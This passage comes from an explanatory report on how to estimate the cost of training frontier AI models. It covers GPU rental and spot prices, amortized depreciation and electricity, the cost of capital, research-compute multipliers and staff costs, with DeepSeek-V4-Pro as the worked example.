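The last step is to multiply the GPU-hours by a price per hour. DeepSeek calculated its figure of about $5.6 million for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, rather than reporting what it spent. The figure excludes the research before the final run. The $2 rate was fair. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page of price data from a semiconductor research firm, lists $1.90 to $2.10 for one-year H100 contracts in the last quarter of 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Customers who rented by the hour were paying $2.85 to $3.15, and at those rates the same run would have cost $7.9 to $8.8 million.

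### Kinds of rental price

A GPU's rental rate also covers the server around it, electricity, cooling, the building and the provider's profit. The rate depends largely on how long the customer commits to renting.

On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop whenever they like. Providers tend to keep an on-demand price unchanged for months, adjusting it only when too many chips are idle or nearly all are taken. So when demand rises, on-demand chips become hard to find before their price goes up.

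Spot capacity is cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a typical spot discount of 46% in November 2026 for the group of chips that includes the H100. Spot is a poor fit for a large pretraining run, which can stop if it loses even a few chips. It works better for generating answers for reinforcement learning, at least with software like DeepSeek's that can resume after an interruption.

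A customer who reserves capacity commits to a fixed period and often pays part of the rent in advance. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most rentals work this way, under negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and smaller AI labs mainly sign for one to three years.

The largest labs sign for four or five years and take whole clusters, often of 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest GPUs or more. These prices are private, but an estimator can sometimes work one out. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists Anthropic's lease of over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at a press-reported $1.25 billion a month. A month has about 730 hours, so the rate is

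$$\frac{1.25 \times 10^{9}}{220{,}000 \times 730} \approx 7.8 \text{ dollars per GPU-hour}$$

That rate is about twice the typical on-demand price of an H100, although most of the cluster's chips are H100s. The true rate would be lower if the payment also covers other capacity. But very few sellers can provide a cluster of that size at once, so a high price is plausible.

Long commitments usually earn a discount, but it can disappear when buyers worry about supply. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts on a price curve from the data company Silicon Data were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to secure chips for later.

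### The gap between large clouds and specialists

The largest cloud companies charge far more than specialist GPU clouds, known as neoclouds. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated in October 2026) collects prices from the providers' own pages. The table shows them per H100-hour, mostly for eight-GPU servers. A dash marks a price that IntuitionLabs does not list.

| Provider | On demand | One-year commitment | Three-year commitment | Spot |
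|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | $12.29 | about $7.90 | about $5.40 | $2.27 |
| Google Cloud | $11.06 | $7.67 | $4.86 | $6.29 |
| Oracle | $10.00 | – | – | – |
| Amazon (AWS) | $6.88 | – | – | – |
| CoreWeave | $6.16 | – | – | – |
| Nebius | $4.50 | – | – | from $0.79 |
| Lambda | $3.99 | – | – | – |

Google's list price with a three-year commitment is higher than Lambda's on-demand hourly price. Large customers negotiate, so few of them are likely to pay the highest prices.

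Using the rental price of a single server can also underestimate the cost of a frontier model, because training one requires many servers with fast links between them. Lambda charges $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for H100 clusters of 16 GPUs or more, rented for between two weeks and a year. That is at least 39% more than it charges per GPU-hour for one eight-GPU server.

### What H100s and B200s cost in late 2026

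Sarı's index is the best public source for comparing chips because it applies the same method to every chip. It takes the median of each provider's weekly listed prices over a month, then the median across providers. For November 2026, this gives on-demand prices of $3.92 per GPU-hour for the H100 and $7.99 for the B200. The index covers only advertised prices, not negotiated ones, and it combines different boards sold under one chip name.

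For the H100, an index also measures what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports this index, which covers completed rentals of H100 SXM modules at specialist clouds and gives larger rentals more weight.

| Measure | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised on-demand median (Sarı) | November | $3.92 | $7.99 |
| Advertised reserved median (Sarı) | November 2 | $3.26 | – |
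| Completed rentals at specialist clouds (EconoTimes) | October 16 | $2.74 | – |
| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | November 28 | – | $9.52 |

In the same week as the $2.74 reading, a separate series of advertised on-demand prices had a median of $3.53. The $2.74 reading is 22% lower, as one would expect since customers negotiate discounts, but the two series cover different providers, so the gap is only a rough measure of those discounts.

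The figure in the last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is a different kind of measure from Sarı's median, so the difference between the two B200 figures doesn't mean the price rose 19% during November.

Chips may also be unavailable at the advertised price. In Sarı's November 5 snapshot, providers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available, although the status of many others was unknown.

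### Why H100 rents rose

Older chips normally get cheaper to rent, and H100 rents fell through 2024 and most of 2025. AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by 44% in June 2025. But the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose 38%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, became available, because they do the same work more cheaply.

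Those figures are the midpoints of 25th-to-75th-percentile ranges from a monthly SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The ranges assume that the customer prepays a quarter of the rent. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, so it sees real transactions but has a commercial interest in a busy market. The table shows the ranges beside the firm's composite index, which combines the survey with posted prices and gives the largest cloud providers more weight.

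| Period | One-year H100 contract | Composite H100 index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The composite index barely moved while contract prices jumped. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so posted prices no longer reflected what a new customer would have to pay.

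SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Coding agents, image and video generators, and popular open models all increased demand for chips. Memory prices rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

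Posted prices caught up later in the year. Between August and October 2026, AWS raised its rate for prepaid blocks of H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97, and Runpod, a smaller cloud, raised its rate from $3.29 to $3.99. Nebius raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1.

The public record for newer chips is less complete, since SemiAnalysis reserves most of its Blackwell contract data for subscribers. Sarı's median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, mostly because the group includes the B200 and B300, which cloud customers could hardly rent in 2024. In early 2026, customers were competing for B200 spot capacity on AWS at $14 an hour, well above the late-2026 prices in the table of current rates.

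By late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said some startups seemed to have rented more than they could use. These are early reports, and EconoTimes still recorded weekly price gains for the H100, H200 and B200 that month.

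Falling prices for using AI models are no guide to GPU rental rates. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of AI tokens fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Matching the price to the chip

A B200 costs twice as much per hour as an H100 but can still do the same work for less. The figure to compare is the cost per operation, which is the hourly price divided by the useful operations per hour. At 35% of their dense 16-bit peaks, and at Sarı's on-demand prices, the two chips compare as follows:

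| | H100 SXM | B200 on an HGX board |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $3.92 | $7.99 |
| Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 |
| Useful FLOP per hour at 35% | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 2.84 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | $3.15 | $2.82 |

The B200 is 10% cheaper per operation than the H100 because it is 2.3 times as fast for twice the price. This advantage would disappear if the B200 reached only 31% utilization while the H100 stayed at 35%. It also depends on using the same kind of price for both chips. Comparing the $2.74 price from completed H100 rentals with the implied B200 price of $9.52 would make the B200 look about 50% more expensive per operation.

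The type of contract can matter more than the chip. On B300s, V4-Pro's pretraining would take 3.1 to 3.9 million GPU-hours, depending on how much time is lost. At Sarı's on-demand median of $9.32 per GPU-hour, they would cost $29 to $36 million, compared with $31 million for 7.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. At the reserved medians of $5.02 for the B300 and $3.26 for the H100, the B300s would cost $16 to $20 million and the H100s $25 million. The reserved medians mix different commitment lengths and may be based on as few as four providers, so the size of the savings is uncertain.

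The worst mistake is to multiply one chip's hours by another chip's price. Multiplying the B300's 3.1 million hours by $2 an hour, a price for H100-class chips, gives about $6 million, which is too low at any of these rates.

### The rental cost of V4-Pro

For V4-Pro, the central estimates are 7.8 million H800-hours for pretraining and 10.5 million including post-training. The American price indexes do not cover the H800, so we have to use the price of the H100, which has the same peak rate.

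| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Pretraining | With post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $13 million | $18 million |
| DeepSeek's assumption for V3 | $2.00 | $16 million | $21 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.40 | $19 million | $25 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $21 million | $29 million |
| Reserved median, November 2026 | $3.26 | $25 million | $34 million |
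| On-demand median, November 2026 | $3.92 | $31 million | $41 million |
| Azure on demand, October 2026 | $12.29 | $96 million | $129 million |

The choice of price alone changes the answer by a factor of seven. The right row depends on the question.

An estimate of what the run cost at the time should use a contract price from the months of training. DeepSeek has not published those dates, but it released the model in April 2026, so much of the training probably took place in late 2025 and early 2026. One-year contracts cost about $1.45 to $2.05 per GPU-hour from October to January, so $2 is slightly high but still reasonable. Using $2 also allows a direct comparison with V3, whose pretraining cost $5.3 million at that price, compared with $16 million for V4-Pro. If DeepSeek owned the chips, its actual cost depended on what it paid for them and how quickly they lost value.

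A newcomer repeating the pretraining today would pay late-2026 prices and need a connected cluster. The run would cost $25 million at the reserved median price and $43 to $48 million at Lambda's cluster prices, so a realistic budget is somewhere between the two. Azure's on-demand price is useful mainly as an upper limit, since nobody planning to rent thousands of GPUs for months would pay by the hour.

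### Published prices in New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators had to choose among these prices when they wrote the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier model safety. The version they passed in June 2025 mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud computing prices when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer.

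Under this rule, regulators don't have to ask what a developer paid, and they can treat owned and rented chips alike. But published prices vary so much that the average depends heavily on which providers and contracts the developer includes. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, which comes to $85 million at the price of completed rentals in October 2026 and $121 million at the on-demand median for November. Llama used too few operations for the bill to cover it, but the cost of a larger model could be ambiguous in the same way.

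Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with a test of whether annual revenue is above $500 million, so the price of a GPU-hour no longer determines which companies count as large.

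## Pricing the GPU-hours on owned hardware

A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin, so a rental price can overstate what a training run cost it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates what the cluster cost to buy, calculates how much of that value the run used up, and adds the cost of electricity.

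### What the cluster cost to buy

The acquisition cost per chip covers the chip itself, its share of the server around it, and its share of the network between servers. An estimator who knows only the price of a single GPU multiplies it by two factors:

$$\text{acquisition cost per chip} = \text{GPU price} \times 1.64 \times 1.23$$

The first factor turns the price of a chip into the price of its share of a server. It is the average for three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100. The second factor adds 23% for networking, assuming it makes up 19% of the finished cluster's cost. An estimator who has the price of a whole server divides it by the number of GPUs and needs only the second factor.

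These two routes give quite different costs per GPU for the H100. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 in 2023 at about $30,700, which the two factors raise to $62,000. It also cites an estimate of $270,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server that year, or $41,500 per GPU with networking. The server route is more reliable here, because a cost breakdown that Cottier and colleagues mention in a footnote implies a chip-to-server factor of only about 1.4 for the H100. Epoch AI's later formula for GPU clusters keeps both factors but subtracts a 15% bulk discount, giving $53,000.

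Eight-GPU H800 servers reportedly sold for about $280,000, or $35,000 per GPU. Networking brings that to about $43,000, so $40,000 is a fair round figure for the all-in price of either chip.

Google's TPUs are harder to price because Google long used them only internally or rented them out. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost $2,203 to make and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for $12,119. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, but the two estimates differ more than fivefold.

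### The value an hour uses up

Chips lose value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues assume that the loss matches the long-run improvement in GPU performance per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10⁻⁰·¹⁴, or 72%, of its value each year.

The first formula gives a chip's value when training starts, t years after the hardware became available:

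$$\text{start value} = \frac{\text{acquisition cost}}{\exp(t \times r \ln 10)}$$

Here r is 0.14, and multiplying by ln 10 (about 2.303) converts it to a rate of 0.322 a year. The second formula gives the part of that value the run uses up:

$$\text{amortized cost} \approx \text{start value} \times \frac{\text{GPU-hours}}{8{,}760} \times r \ln 10$$

The hourly charge is 32% of the chip's starting value divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. This is an approximation, because the charge stays constant while the chip's value falls. Over a full year, it would add up to 32% of the starting value instead of 28%, but the difference is negligible for a run of a few months.

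A new chip that cost $40,000 all-in loses

$$40{,}000 \times \frac{0.322}{8{,}760} \approx 1.47 \text{ dollars per hour}$$

Companies normally use straight-line depreciation in their accounts, which spreads the price evenly over an assumed life. Over three years, the same chip costs $1.52 an hour, and over five years $0.91. Under Cottier and colleagues' rule, the hourly cost starts close to the three-year figure but falls as the chip ages, to $1.07 after one year and $0.77 after two. After three years, the chip still has 38% of its original value under their rule and none under the three-year schedule.

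### Adding electricity

The energy formula multiplies five numbers:

$$\text{energy cost} = \text{price per kWh} \times \text{rated power} \times \text{average draw} \times \text{overhead} \times \text{GPU-hours}$$

The rated power should cover the whole server, not only the GPUs. A server with eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory, draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Average draw is the share of rated power that the hardware uses during training, which Cottier and colleagues put at 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. The overhead covers cooling and power distribution, and Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.14 for data centers that specialize in AI.

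American industrial customers paid an average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, so the energy for one GPU-hour costs

$$0.0917 \times 1.275 \times 0.75 \times 1.14 \approx 0.10 \text{ dollars}$$

This brings the total for a new $40,000 chip to $1.57 an hour under the 0.14 rule. Straight-line depreciation over three years gives $1.62 an hour, and over five years $1.01. Electricity adds little even where it is expensive, since doubling its price would add only ten cents an hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows the same imbalance for a whole site, where a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

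### The same calculation for a Blackwell rack

Buyers usually get Nvidia's newer chips in racks, and published prices for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs range from $3 million to $6.5 million. Analysts at the bank HSBC estimated $3 million, Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million per rack, and a source told Tom's Hardware that the price was $6 to $6.5 million.

The best evidence comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), for which a venture investor reviewed recent purchase orders. The racks in those orders cost just under $5 million each. The orders were small, so large buyers probably pay less. Adding 23% for the network and dividing by the rack's 72 GPUs gives about $85,000 per GPU. Data Gravity's own figure for an installed rack is $5.68 million, or $79,000 per GPU, but it leaves out the central network switches.

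The rack draws up to 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, so electricity costs about $0.15 per GPU-hour. Using a rack's published power is safer than scaling up from the chip's. Nvidia rates each GPU at 1.4 kilowatts. Multiplying that by 1.82, the factor Epoch AI uses to account for the rest of an H100 server, would overstate this rack's power by 31%.

| Cost per GPU-hour, new hardware | H100 or H800 | GB300 |
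|---|---|---|
| All-in price per GPU | $40,000 | $85,000 |
| Depreciation at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year | $1.47 | $3.13 |
| Straight-line depreciation over three years | $1.52 | $3.23 |
| Straight-line depreciation over five years | $0.91 | $1.94 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.15 |

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on owned chips

If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on H800s, the chips were no longer new. Nvidia first shipped the H800 in late 2022, and the US banned its sale to China in October 2023. Cottier and colleagues count a GPU's age from 90 days after that type of GPU went on sale, which for the H800 means early 2023. If V4-Pro's training began in autumn 2025, the chips' age t was about 2.5 years, and each $40,000 chip was worth about $17,900 when training started. Each chip then lost $0.66 of value per hour of training, and electricity brought the hourly cost to $0.76.

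| Basis | Per GPU-hour, with electricity | Pretraining | With post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, 0.14 rule, 2.5 years old | $0.76 | $6 million | $8 million |
| H800, straight-line over five years | $1.01 | $8 million | $11 million |
| H800, 0.14 rule, new | $1.57 | $12 million | $16 million |
| H800, straight-line over three years | $1.62 | $13 million | $17 million |
| GB300, 0.14 rule, new | $3.28 | $10–13 million | – |

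The table uses the same GPU-hours as the rental estimates. The first row is the closest to the published method, and its cost is well under half of the $16 million needed to rent GPUs for the same pretraining at $2 an hour. The three-year row is the least plausible for DeepSeek, because most of the chips' assumed life would have passed before training began.

### Amortized cost and acquisition cost

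OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive of the models Cottier and colleagues analyzed, which were released up to the end of 2023. They estimated that its final training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy, and that the cluster cost $800 million to acquire. Google's Gemini Ultra came second, with an estimated amortized cost of $30 million.

The formula predicts the 20-fold gap for GPT-4, because a two-month run uses up only about 5% of a new chip's value. The developer keeps the other 95% for its next model.

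Cottier and colleagues also priced the same kind of runs at cloud rates, and the results were about twice as high on average, even though they normally used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment. They recommend the amortized method for frontier models, whose developers mostly own their hardware or have private deals. But the two models they could check against outside figures suggest that it may run low:

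- For BLOOM, an open model trained on a public grant, the project's budget implies a final run of about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million and the cloud estimate $2 million.
- For Meta's OPT-175B, the training logbook implies $1.98 million. The amortized estimate was $0.7 million and the cloud estimate $1.5 million.

Amortized cost is the right measure for a company that keeps its chips busy with one project after another and wants to know what each model cost. It is misleading for anyone who must buy a cluster before they can train. They need enough money to cover the full acquisition cost, which depends on how quickly they want to finish. On 2,048 H800s, V4-Pro's pretraining would take 158 days, and the cluster would cost $82 million. Finishing in 60 days would take about 5,400 chips, which would cost $217 million. The GPU-hours, and therefore the amortized cost, are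 the same in both cases.

A newcomer would need 30 to 38 GB300 racks to finish in 60 days, which would cost about $185 to $230 million at the August 2026 price. If it also had to build the site, that would add $60 to $75 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt of server power for everything except the computing hardware. The added cost would probably be higher, because the estimate is based on large sites, which have economies of scale that small ones don't.

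Borrowing reduces the cash a buyer needs but doesn't remove the barrier. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders typically finance 70% to 80% of a GPU cluster's value, so the newcomer would still have to find roughly $40 to $70 million for the racks. Lenders also usually want a long rental contract or a guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating, which a new lab is unlikely to have.

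The cost depends just as much on what happens to the chips after training. Suppose a government agency buys the $217 million H800 cluster new, trains one model and sells the chips after six months. Under the 0.14 rule, it loses about 15% of the price, or $32 million. If it can't find a buyer and has no other use for the chips, the model costs it the full $217 million.

### Old chips that kept their value

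The depreciation rate is the most disputed number in the cost model. Cottier and colleagues took it from earlier research on GPU performance per dollar, which gave a 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.18. A newer Epoch AI analysis of chip purchases found that performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to a rate of 0.17. At that rate, old chips should have lost value slightly faster than the cost model predicts.

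Until late 2025, rental prices fell almost exactly as the rule predicted. One-year H100 contracts cost about $2.80 an hour in early 2024. A decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year would have brought them to $1.64 by October 2025, and the actual price was $1.70. But by March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, while the rule predicted $1.43.

SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. On the cloud company CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said older chips were renting for as much as they had years before, or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, CoreWeave has signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. CoreWeave has an interest in saying that old chips hold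 their value, but the signed A100 contract is better evidence of this than a forecast would be.

The A100 also has the longest price record. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026), who also wrote the Data Gravity analysis, calculates that the chip's rental price has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, compared with 28% under the 0.14 rule. Zeoli compares Amazon's launch price with a range of later market prices, so the like-for-like decline may have been even slower.

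Others argue that chips lose their value sooner than company accounts assume. Brightman, as reported in Fortune (2026), concludes from H100 profits that AI hardware is economically obsolete after about three years, while the largest cloud companies depreciate it over five or six. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's technology policy center (CITP) argues in the post *AI Chip Lifespans* that rents in December 2025, $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, barely covered operating costs. That seems wrong, since Zeoli puts the cash cost of running either chip at about $0.40 an hour.

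Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. If a data center's power supply is fixed, its operator may do better to scrap a working chip and use the power for a newer one. How soon scrapping makes sense depends on the workload. Kshirsagar cites an index in which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient, but a GB300 rack delivers only about 1.7 times as much peak 16-bit compute per kilowatt as an H100 server. For 16-bit training, that gain is a weak reason to scrap a chip that is already paid for, especially when new ones are hard to get.

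Physical wear reduces the hardware's value much less than falling prices do. Zeoli cites records from a university computing cluster that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 figure covers only 146 days, but even several times that rate would be small compared with a 28% annual loss of value.

The estimate for V4-Pro barely depends on the depreciation rate. A higher rate removes a larger share of the chip's value each hour, but it also leaves the chip worth less when training starts. For a chip 2.5 years old, these two effects nearly cancel. The H800 loses $0.59 an hour at a rate of 0.10 and $0.66 at 0.14, and no constant rate gives more than $0.67.

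The bigger problem is that the rate wasn't constant. The rule holds only if anyone who wants a newer chip can buy one, and in early 2026 they couldn't. If H800s followed the H100 market, DeepSeek's chips may have gained value while V4-Pro was training. The amortized cost would then be negative, even though the run clearly cost something. DeepSeek gave up other uses of the chips, and in a shortage a rental price measures the value of those uses better than a depreciation schedule does.

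### Idle time and the cost of capital

The amortized formula charges a model only for the hours it was training, but owned chips also lose value while they wait for the next job. Data Gravity spreads the cost of an installed GB300 rack over five years and adds about $318,000 a year for data center space. Each GPU-hour in use then costs $2.56 if customers use the rack 90% of the time, $2.88 at 80%, and $3.84 at 60%. These percentages are not MFU, and they shouldn't count crashes during a run as idle time, because whole-run utilization already covers them.

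Cottier and colleagues also left out the cost of capital, meaning the interest on a loan or the return the owner could have earned on the money elsewhere. A capital recovery factor includes it. This is the share of the purchase price that an owner must recover each year to repay the price with interest at rate i over n years:

$$\text{capital recovery factor} = \frac{i}{1 - (1+i)^{-n}}$$

Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9% for a project with Meta's backing, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. Over five years, those rates give factors of 0.237 and 0.264. The hourly cost of a $40,000 chip rises from $0.91 with no interest to $1.08 at 5.9% and $1.20 at 10%. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 in its data center model. The assumed life of the equipment affects the model's result more than the interest rate does. The annual cost of a one-gigawatt site is $8.5 billion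 in the model, but a three-year life would raise it to about $13 billion and a seven-year life would lower it to $7 billion.

For an H100-class chip financed at 10%, capital costs $1.20 an hour and Zeoli's figure for space and power adds $0.40, for a total of $1.60. If the chip is in use 80% of the time, each useful hour costs $2.00, the same as the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. At that rate, V4-Pro's pretraining would again cost about $16 million. Much of the saving shown by the simpler calculation therefore comes from leaving out interest, idle hours and the building.

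## Costs beyond the final training run

The prices given so far for DeepSeek-V4-Pro cover only the training that produced the released model. DeepSeek also had to pay for experiments, abandoned runs and staff, which can easily cost more than the final run. Outsiders can rarely see these costs, so an estimator usually multiplies the cost of the final run by a ratio of total to final-run cost from companies that have disclosed more.

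### Final runs as a share of research compute

The best recent ratios come from Denain and Wu, who compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending in documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

A company pays for a model's research months before releasing the model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. The last column below shows each company's spending multiplied by its share.

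| Company | Spending period | Models released | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

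All three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final training runs. The exact percentages are much less certain, and two of them depend heavily on a single model.

For MiniMax, that model is Hailuo 02, which generates video. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for its training cost is $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two shares. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total.

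For OpenAI it is GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million, or most of the $480 million in the table. OpenAI's total is also partly a guess. Press reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so OpenAI would have incurred $2 billion of research costs in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter's spending was a projection.

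Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high. Its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but omits the cost of any research on the equipment Z.ai owns and leases.

Matching by one quarter can't fully separate one generation of models from the next. When a company's budget is growing quickly, much of its current spending goes towards unreleased models, so the final runs look small beside the research budget even if every experiment eventually contributes to a product.

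The percentages are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Research uses chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between experiments. If research ran at half the utilization of the final runs, final runs that made up 10% of spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Denain and Wu hoped that more stock market listings would provide data like this. Anthropic filed for its own listing in October 2026. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.

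That total can't replace the research figures in the table, because it also includes the cost of running models for customers. Outsiders would have to estimate that cost to subtract it, but *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the filing doesn't report how many tokens the models processed for customers, what a token cost, or how much of the contracted computing capacity was in use. If half of the $18.8 billion went to research, and final runs took 10% to 23% of that half, they would have cost $0.9 to $2.1 billion. The half is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

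Anthropic's expense is also a poor guide to how many chips it used. The third-quarter figure included $5 billion of short-term compute, priced well above the company's long-term contracts. Anthropic must also pay for many of its commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 70% of the value of a $630 billion set of infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. Future figures may be hard to compare with these because Anthropic has started leasing equipment directly, which accounting rules treat more like an investment than a purchase of services.

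### Multipliers for a single model

An older method starts from the final run and multiplies it. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The range is their 90% interval, and it covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based it on four pieces of evidence:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which implies a multiplier of at least 1.14. The true figure is almost certainly higher, since this leaves out failures and other experiments.
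- About 63% of the compute for BLOOM went on smaller models, which implies a multiplier of 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure gave a 1:2 ratio of experimentation to training. That implies 1.5, but "training" there includes some retraining and tuning.

The upper limit of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might need, and none of the four cases reaches it.

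Dividing 1 by the share makes the two methods comparable. Denain and Wu's shares give multipliers of 10.4 for OpenAI, 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai, all above Cottier and colleagues' range.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. The older multiplier covers the work towards one model, while a company's research budget also pays for basic research, models it never releases and work on the next generation. The multiplier is also based on early projects. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before developers spent much on synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, so its developers had less to discover.

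Low utilization in research explains another part of the difference between the estimates. Cottier and colleagues derived their multiplier partly from FLOP counts, while Denain and Wu compared spending. If research runs at half the utilization of the final training run, a company whose spending implies a multiplier of 10 would have a multiplier of only 5.5 in FLOP.

The two methods are therefore compatible, because the older multiplier applies to a project to build one model and the company shares apply to a developer's whole research programme. At $2 per GPU-hour, V4-Pro's final run costs about $21 million, including post-training. The older multiplier gives $25 to $84 million for the project's compute, while the company shares give $93 to $219 million for V4-Pro's portion of the research programme.

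### Staff

None of these figures includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra with a simple product:

$$\text{staff cost} = \text{contributors} \times \text{share of full-time work} \times \text{annual pay} \times \text{years}$$

The staff cost estimates start with the number of contributors listed in each model's paper. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assume that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model, with a range of 5% to 80%. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits. At 20% of their time and median pay, GPT-4's 284 contributors were equivalent to 57 full-time employees and cost about $19 million a year.

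Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models, or 19% to 33% without equity. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably unusual. Its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and Google gets its own chips cheaply, which makes staff a larger share of the total.

These percentages assume that the developer owns its hardware. At cloud prices, which were about twice as high, the same staff would make up only about 17% to 32% of the total. Estimating staff costs from the size of the team is safer than adding a fixed percentage to a rental bill.

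Staff pay may have changed a lot since these models came out, and there is little newer data on it. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

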